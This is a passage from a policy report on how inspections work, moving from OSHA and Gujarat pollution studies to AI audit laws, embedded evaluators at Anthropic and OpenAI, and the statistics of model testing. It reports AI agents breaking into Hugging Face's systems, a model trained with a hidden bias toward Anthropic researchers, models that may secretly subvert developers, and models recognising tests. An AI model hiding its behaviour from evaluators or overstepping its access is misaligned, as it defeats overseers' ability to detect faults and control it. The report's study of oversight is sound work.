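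The 3 per cent figure is the effect of being selected for inspection, and OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of the workplaces it selected. If the whole benefit came from the inspections themselves, each one reduced injuries by about 4 per cent (3 divided by 0.8), or 0.8 injuries.

Even this is probably too low, because OSHA later inspected many of the workplaces it had not drawn. In the appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel show how the two groups became more alike:

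| By the end of | Drawn and inspected | Not drawn but inspected | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year of the draw | 18% | 0% | 18 |
| One year later | 73% | 6% | 67 |
| Two years later | 76% | 17% | 59 |
| Three years later | 78% | 24% | 54 |
| Four years later | 78% | 28% | 50 |

The difference averages about 50 percentage points over the five years, so a 3 per cent effect of selection would imply an effect of about 6 per cent for an actual inspection. The published paper by Johnson and colleagues reports a 9 per cent effect, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Other changes in the analysis, such as the longer follow-up, presumably explain the gap between 6 and 9 per cent.

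An agency needs both kinds of estimate. It can use the effect of selection to predict what will happen if it adds a workplace to its list, given that some visits will never take place, and the effect of inspection to judge what a completed visit achieves.

If the published estimate is right, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, a benefit worth far more than the inspection cost OSHA. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs society about $53,500 in 2018 dollars, so preventing 2.4 of them is worth about $128,000. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. This comparison leaves out what employers spent correcting the faults.

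One weakness is that the injury figures came from the employers. Inspectors told them they were being visited because of their high injury rates, so some may have underreported injuries afterwards to avoid another visit. The researchers concentrated on serious injuries, which employers tend to report more accurately, and OSHA audited a random sample of the reports. About 15 per cent of the study sample had no later injury data, but the proportion was almost the same in both groups.

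The federal result (3 per cent) and the Californian result (9.4 per cent) are closer than they appear. The Californian study compared firms that Cal/OSHA had at least tried to inspect with uninspected firms, so its result is closer to the effect of being inspected than to the effect of being selected for inspection. The federal estimates of the effect of inspection range from 4 to 9 per cent, all within the Californian interval.

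Inspections may also have had different effects in the two groups of workplaces. The Californian firms had 34 employees on average, while OSHA's survey generally covered workplaces with at least 40. Small firms are less likely to employ a safety specialist, so an inspector may have more to teach them. The Californian study also counted all compensated injuries, not only those that caused days off work. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered.

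### A second federal trial

In 2011 OSHA took part in another trial, this time with random assignment planned for research. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for 2,520 workplaces. Some received a letter warning them about their high injury rate, some were due to receive a letter and an inspection, and the rest were controls.

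Injury rates were later 7.4 per cent lower at workplaces assigned a letter and an inspection than at their controls. But the confidence interval ran from a 24.7 per cent fall to a 9.9 per cent rise, so the result is compatible with the 9 per cent reduction in the earlier trial, a much larger reduction or none. This trial is therefore not evidence that inspections are ineffective.

The main problem was missing data. The evaluators had planned to use OSHA's annual injury survey, but OSHA cancelled it in 2012. They relied instead on figures collected by inspectors at follow-up inspections, many of which never took place. They had no later injury rates for 47 per cent of the workplaces assigned an inspection and 71 per cent of the controls. They gave more weight to workplaces that resembled the missing ones, but this can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

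OSHA also failed to keep the groups separate. It did not carry out 27 per cent of the planned inspections, and it mistakenly listed most of the controls on its website as having received warning letters. An agency that wants to evaluate its inspections should first secure a source of injury data that does not depend on inspectors, such as insurance claims.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who tested new terms for Gujarat's private auditors, also ran an experiment with the state regulator's own inspectors (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the rate of inspection at one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly.

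This was partly because the extra visits reached fewer of the worst polluters than the visits Gujarat's regulator chose itself. The regulator usually inspected half of all plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten inspections. It also seldom punished plants that were only slightly over the limit, so a random visit to one of them was unlikely to change much.

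Suppose that 10 of 100 plants pollute badly enough for the regulator to act. Twenty random inspections will reach about two of them. If the regulator chooses which twenty plants to inspect and reaches six of them, its inspections will do three times as much good. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the actual ratio was about three, but this estimate comes from a simulation that depends on their model of how the regulator chooses plants and how plants respond. The experiment shows only that random extra visits achieved little. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so it could have targeted inspections better with better information.

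Evidence from the federal lottery also suggests that better targeting would help. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict which workplaces would benefit most from an inspection. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. Inspecting the workplaces where the most injuries were expected would have done nearly as well, and that rule is easier to explain to an employer or a judge.

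An agency that inspects only the sites it suspects can't find out whether its suspicions are right, so it should also inspect a small random sample. If inspectors visit 300 randomly chosen workplaces and find violations at 40 per cent, the share they would have found by visiting every workplace is probably between 34 and 46 per cent. By repeating this every year using the same methods, the agency can see whether compliance is changing. The random inspections would deter few employers, but they would make the agency's other figures much easier to interpret.

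### Publicised penalties and other deterrence

The lottery compares workplaces that OSHA drew with those it did not, but employers in both groups knew that an inspector might come one day. If this threat alone halved injuries everywhere and an actual visit reduced them by another 3 per cent, this comparison would detect only the 3 per cent. The estimates for the steamboat acts include deterrence because they compare the years before and after a law, but they can't rule out other causes.

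An inspection may also affect neighbouring workplaces and others with the same owner. Researchers have designed a study that uses OSHA's lottery to test this, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. If such effects exist, some of the uninspected workplaces in the lottery benefited too, and the trial underestimated what inspections achieve.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, measured the related effect of publicising violations. From 2009, OSHA issued press releases about violations that led to penalties of at least $40,000. It sent them to local media and trade publications, Safety+Health reported. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below $40,000 were probably much alike except for the press release, so Johnson could compare what happened at other workplaces after cases on either side of the threshold.

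After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. At $3,400 each, those inspections would cost more than $700,000.

The comparison would be less reliable if employers close to the threshold could negotiate their penalties down to avoid publicity. Compliance is also hard to measure because OSHA observes it only where it inspects, as Johnson discusses in an appendix. If a press release led workers to complain about dangerous plants, inspectors would visit more dangerous ones and find more violations, even if most employers had improved. The fall in injuries is supporting evidence because people get hurt whether or not an inspector visits.

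The effect may have weakened since, because it probably depends on people reading about the penalty and being able to pressure their own employers. The American Economic Association, which published the study, points to the decline of unions and local news. An inspector also has to find a violation before OSHA can issue a press release about it, so publicity can only supplement inspections. If OSHA publicised every violation, people might pay less attention to each one.

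### Rare catastrophes

None of these studies shows whether inspections prevent disasters like those at West or Upper Big Branch. Suppose one workplace in 10,000 has a catastrophe each year and inspections halve this risk. Following 13,251 workplaces for four years gives about 53,000 workplace-years. If half the workplaces were inspected, we would expect about 2.7 catastrophes in the uninspected half and 1.3 in the inspected half, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

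To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving in catastrophes, researchers would need a trial large enough to expect about 47 without inspection and 23 with it. This would take about 940,000 workplace-years, almost 18 times as many as in the federal trial. Few hazardous industries have enough sites for this, and a regulator could hardly leave half of its reactors or dams uninspected for an experiment.

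A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence that inspections work. If each of the 731 American underground coal mines of fiscal 2006 had a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, there would be a disaster about every 16 months on average, but also a 5 per cent chance of four years without any. Four years without a disaster therefore would not prove that a regulator had succeeded, because the industry could still be very dangerous.

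Ordinary injuries do not predict rare explosions well, so counting them is a poor substitute for counting disasters. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting inspections by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that comply fully and misses firms whose working conditions have not yet caused serious harm. A 9 per cent fall in serious injuries therefore doesn't show how much inspections reduce the risk of an explosion.

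Regulators can instead count events that often precede a disaster, such as gas leaks, cracked nozzles or pressure readings above a limit. These events are more common than disasters, so a trial can detect changes in them. But they must have a known connection with the disaster, and someone other than the owner should be able to check the count, because a fall in reported leaks may otherwise only mean that the owner has stopped reporting them.

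Another approach is to measure each step that must succeed for an inspection to prevent harm. If inspectors complete 90 per cent of visits, find a fault 60 per cent of the time and get 80 per cent of the faults they find corrected before failure, they prevent about 43 per cent of the disasters that such faults would cause (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8). An agency can measure the first number from its records, the second with planted faults and the third with return visits, without waiting for a disaster. It can also use the calculation to compare improvements. Completing every visit would raise the result only to 48 per cent, while finding 90 per cent of faults would raise it to about 65 per cent.

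This method leaves out deterrence, so it would understate the benefit of inspections. It also assumes that the planted faults resemble the ones that cause disasters. That assumption would have been false at San Bruno if the trial had planted only corrosion.

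## What AI inspection rules require, and who carries them out

Nobody can yet make this kind of calculation for frontier AI models, because governments have hardly begun to require inspections of them. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires anyone outside an AI developer to examine a frontier model before its release. The European Union can evaluate models but is not required to, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028. Most other American measures are bills or voluntary commitments.

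China comes closest to inspection before release. Since August 2023, a company there has had to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the government before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessment focuses mainly on the text and images the service produces, including politically forbidden content, and much less on whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

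| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | What the examiner looks at, and when | Examiner | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | The model, whenever officials decide to | EU's AI Office, or experts appointed for it | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model; fines |
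| New York City Local Law 144 | In force; enforcement began in July 2023 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and race, within the year before use | Auditor hired by the employer or the tool's seller | No consequence under this law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in January 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance and internal controls, yearly | Auditor hired by the developer | Penalties if the developer broke the act |
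| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from January 2029 | AI auditors | Auditors' expertise and independence | State agency | Loss of registration or of official status |
| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary | Developers of covered frontier models | The model, for up to 30 days before other partners get it | Federal agencies | No power to block release |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Safety controls, on no set schedule | Independent assessors | No legal consequence |
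| American AI Security Act | Bill | Developers of covered foundation models | Dangerous capabilities, before release | National Security Agency | Developer must usually carry out recommendations before release |

### The European Union's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must test such a model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must reduce the risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

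Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or when officials want to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model, and can demand access to it through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code.

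If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses, or that denies access for an evaluation, can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No American agency has powers over AI models comparable to those of the EU's AI Office. But Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the office to evaluate models without requiring it to, and sets no minimum number of evaluations. Developers also don't have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The certifier in the PIP breast implant case similarly had powers that it had no general duty to use, and it never tested an implant.

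A voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Developers that sign agree to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Few organisations can do this work, so developers may often be able to use the second exemption.

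### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Its most demanding duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The act aims to prevent catastrophes, which the Illinois General Assembly's text defines as single incidents in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

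Each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor needs proven expertise in frontier model safety and must judge whether the developer substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million in more serious cases.

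The penalties are small for such companies. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. The published report may be a stronger incentive, because customers, investors and journalists can read it.

The audit is more like reading a boiler owner's log than testing the boiler. A developer could pass by following its own safety plan, even if the plan was weak. A yearly audit also can't serve as a check before release. A developer that releases a model every three months will release four between audits, and the average model will be on sale for six months before the next audit.

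Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An auditor therefore can't own shares in the developer, but it can presumably depend on the developer's fees, because the Illinois law requires the developer to hire the auditor.

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, has since January 2026 required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to have an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require one either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. It also argues that California needs more organisations able to check developers'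 claims.

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate those organisations. One of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029, according to Mondaq. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or use anyone who was responsible at the client for what is being audited within the past 12 months. They must keep their records for ten years, and each report must describe the deficiencies found and the limits of the audit. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. These rules do not stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it dislikes.

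The other law, SB 813, creates a higher, optional status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. An early version would have given developers a strong reason to use these auditors. If one had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

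The legislature was right to weaken this protection while developers still choose their own auditors. If paying for certification gave developers a legal presumption, they would look for the most lenient certifier, as polluting plants in Gujarat could under the old terms.

Newsom also issued an executive order on 18 September, which brought the deadline for publishing the criteria for this higher status forward to 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register of auditors. The order also called for expert advice on whether the state should place verification organisations inside frontier developers, have those organisations check developers' risk assessments, require a government-verified "kill switch", and widen incident reports to cover loss of control. The state's Government Operations Agency had until 16 November to send the governor recommendations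 developed with these experts. Developers do not have to follow the recommendations unless California makes them law.

### Federal access before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reported that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. Developers therefore face no legal penalty for declining to take part, or for releasing a model that government testers found dangerous.

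The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but does not specify how evaluators should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". In this report's terms, it includes a sort of duty but no standard, right of access or legal consequence.

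The American AI Security Act would go much further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a covered model, with information about its training, safety tests and intended use, before its first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

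This would make the review a hold point, a stage that a project can't pass until inspectors have accepted it. But the bill lets the developer release the model if the government misses its deadline. Suppose six developers each submit six models or major updates a year, and each review takes one team 30 days. The NSA would need three teams working all year. If Congress paid for only two, the agency could complete 24 reviews, and developers could release the other 12 without a review.

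The deadline protects developers from an agency that delays indefinitely, and the prospect of missing it would pressure the NSA to hire enough people. That pressure may not be enough, since MSHA missed its required number of mine inspections for years. Under the steamboat act of 1852, by contrast, a boat without satisfactory evidence of compliance got no papers. As a compromise, a developer could ask a judge to permit release after the deadline, so that the government would have to explain the delay and a dangerous model would not be released automatically.

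The bill went to two House committees in November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors can introduce it again.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the only AI audit requirement that has been in force long enough for anyone to study compliance. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often a tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

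The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. An employer that skips the audit or the notice can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

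Few employers appear to do any of this. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13.

The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city reads this narrowly to mean that the tool's score must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override a person's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and an employer that decides its tool does not qualify need not say so. The 18 employers that published an audit would be nearly half of those required to do so if a tenth of the 391 used covered tools, but only 9 per cent if half did.

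In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, and it received two from July 2023 to June 2025. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. Even those who tried might not have got through, because the city's helpline staff failed to direct three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the right department.

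The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors could only call them potential because the law leaves so much to the employer's judgement, but such a large difference suggests that the department was not looking closely.

A city could solve most of this by requiring every large employer to state each year whether it uses a covered tool, with a penalty for false statements. A missing statement would then be a violation that officials could find without visiting the employer. Illinois has an easier task because very few companies have both a model above its computing threshold and $500 million in revenue. But the state doesn't know how much computing each developer used, so requiring a similar statement from developers would help there too.

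### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have mostly tested frontier models through an external interface shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. Developers came under pressure to offer more than this after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

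On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer like this, with continuing access to its systems or staff.

Evaluators quickly published their own terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum dated 18 September. The letter asks for evaluators that no AI developer owns and that have no other significant business with the developer. It rules out payment that depends on the findings, and asks for funding that continues even when they embarrass the company. It also says evaluators should be able to see what senior risk staff see, speak to employees privately and report directly to the board.

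*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later by the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It suggests starting with three subjects: how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

As late as 5 October, however, both companies privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that assessors would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports.

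Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October, with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees have laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest, where an evaluator does a narrow review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's partnership with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, is at an early stage.

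On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each has its own subject, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and will test the company's monitoring.
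- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check models' behaviour after training.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's terms are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

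| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can use | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
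| Unfavourable findings | Anthropic cannot veto them | OpenAI cannot remove them merely for being unfavourable |
| Public objection | METR can dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides | Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions |

The limits on talking to staff drew the most criticism. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk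 to employees at all.

An employee who knows about a fault may be unwilling to describe it through a channel that the employer controls. OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. The reports do not establish why OpenAI fired the three, but the firings may make other employees more cautious with assessors. Protection from retaliation should therefore cover the developer's staff as well as the evaluators.

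OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The claim about standards is only partly convincing, because evaluators had published minimum conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had already accepted broader terms. But a narrow assessment can still be useful. METR may set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and Apollo will test four specific claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it in internal use. Readers can check whether Apollo addressed each claim, which is harder to do with a general review.

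Goodfire is the furthest from being an independent inspector. Its main readers are the researchers whose work it analyses, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluator

METR's record suggests that an evaluator can be critical even when the developer invites it in. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems doing AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic continued and then expanded the relationship. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for such work, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Donors fund the work instead, and METR reported in August that it had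 raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer, which can deny it access next time. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had not led them to remove anything important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

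Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison omits that bank examiners work for the government, so a bank can neither choose nor dismiss them. The federal office that supervises national banks covers its costs by charging all of them fees, so no examiner's salary depends on one bank's goodwill.

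A state could apply the same principle to AI without employing all the evaluators itself. It would keep a list of qualified organisations, which California is about to create for other reasons, and assign them to developers. Every covered developer would pay into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators a fixed rate. A second organisation would repeat some of the tests. This is easier for software than for chimney gas because the developer can preserve the exact version of the model that the first organisation tested. In Gujarat, similar terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

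Cost is the weakest objection to this plan. A team of six would cost $3 million a year, assuming $500,000 a person including overheads. That is 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois covers, and 0.015 per cent for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. A larger team would be better. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Even 30 people would cost the larger developer less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue, though they would also need computing power to run tests.

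Secrecy is a more serious problem. A rotating assessor would carry detailed knowledge of one developer's methods to its competitor, and some of what an assessor needs to know to judge a model's risk is also commercially valuable. Developers have discussed having their own staff watch assessors at work, which would make private interviews impossible. Their other proposal, barring an assessor from working at two developers at once, is more reasonable. A state could assign each assessor to one developer for several years, require a break before they move to another, and punish disclosure of trade secrets, as federal law already does for government employees. But an assessor on a longer assignment may come to share the developer's assumptions, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant.

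The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have named six evaluation organisations between them, and METR works with both. Most of the six specialise, so a state that wanted someone to review biological risks might have only one or two candidates, too few for random selection. Governments also compete with developers for the same people. *Trust but Verify* had 13 authors and five advisers, of whom one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Gottheimer argues that private testers also lack the security clearances needed to replace government reviews, which matters most for tests involving weapons.

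State assignment could also let politicians punish a developer they disliked or send a lenient evaluator to one they favoured. Published criteria and a fixed rotation would limit this, but rotation works only if there are enough evaluating organisations.

Until more experts are available to do these evaluations, a state could take a smaller step by letting the developer propose an evaluator, paying that evaluator from a common fund, and forbidding the developer from ending the assessment or reducing access without the state's consent. Developers would keep some influence over who examines them, but this would remove much of the pressure that METR and Redwood described and would not require additional experts.

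## Inspecting an AI model for faults that testing may not show

Once state agencies, hired auditors and embedded assessors have access to a model, they all have to find faults that may appear only under conditions nobody thought to test. The methods engineers use on boilers and bridges solve part of this technical problem.

### How a model differs from a bridge

A faulty AI model usually misbehaves only in response to some inputs, whereas a crack in a bridge is there whether or not anyone drives across. For example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained a model to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. An evaluator who never mentioned working at Anthropic could question this model at length without seeing the fault.

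A model acquires such a fault in training, so the fault is present from the first day and does not grow with age. Engineers can calculate an inspection interval from how fast a crack grows, but an unchanged model has no such growth rate. Evaluators who repeat last year's tests on it will mostly get the same results.

The system around the model changes much faster. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that the same model can become riskier when its developer gives it a new tool, relaxes a filter or changes which requests it handles. They warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Customers can also use a model for new purposes. A tendency to invent facts does little harm when the model suggests names for pets, but it could lead to a patient's death when the model advises doctors.

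Re-inspection should therefore follow changes to the model, its tools or its use. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, while software continuously monitors the product's behavior for changes. They would keep fixed intervals, such as six months or a year, for reviewing things that change slowly, like a company's management and security.

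Models are also easier to test than bridges in one respect, because a developer can copy a model exactly. Evaluators can test it millions of times and make changes to a copy that would ruin the product, such as removing its safeguards. The 2001 study of American bridge inspectors, by contrast, used only seven bridges. But copying a model also copies its faults, so thousands of users can run into the same fault on the same day, whereas a bad weld weakens only one pipeline.

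### What a clean test result proves

Suppose evaluators run a model 3,000 times and see no failures. If the model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. This is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001, and smaller when p is higher. The evaluators can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. In general, the 95 per cent upper bound after a series of runs without a failure is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

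A rate of 0.1 per cent sounds low, but at ten million uses a day it allows 10,000 failures every day:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but evaluators can't tell from the test. If one run fails, they need about 4.7 million runs instead of 3 million to support a bound of one in a million. This is affordable for short conversations, since three million of them at one cent each would cost $30,000. If each run is a long task that costs $5 in computing, three million runs would cost $15 million.

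Evaluators also have to recognise the failures, and since nobody can read three million conversations, they use another AI model to grade them. If the grader detects only 60 per cent of failures, three million runs with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 600,000 rather than one in a million.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose evaluators write 30 scenarios and run each 100 times. If the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, they have only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 10 per cent.

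Most importantly, the tests must resemble real use. If a model fails only when someone asks about a particular drug, and no test mentions that drug, the model can pass a billion tests without revealing the fault. A low failure rate on ordinary requests also doesn't protect against people who want the model to misbehave, because they will keep rewording a request until it works. To guard against deliberate misuse, evaluators have to search for failures as persistently as an attacker would.

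### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes it harder to assume that test results reflect how the model behaves in use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, because it is trained on enormous amounts of text and on graded tasks.

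The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, warns that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Developers describe the same problem in their system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model does not always put into words.

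Researchers at OpenAI measured how easily a model can recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave the company's GPT-5.2 model records of its own behaviour and asked it which came from tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38 per cent of the records from real use.

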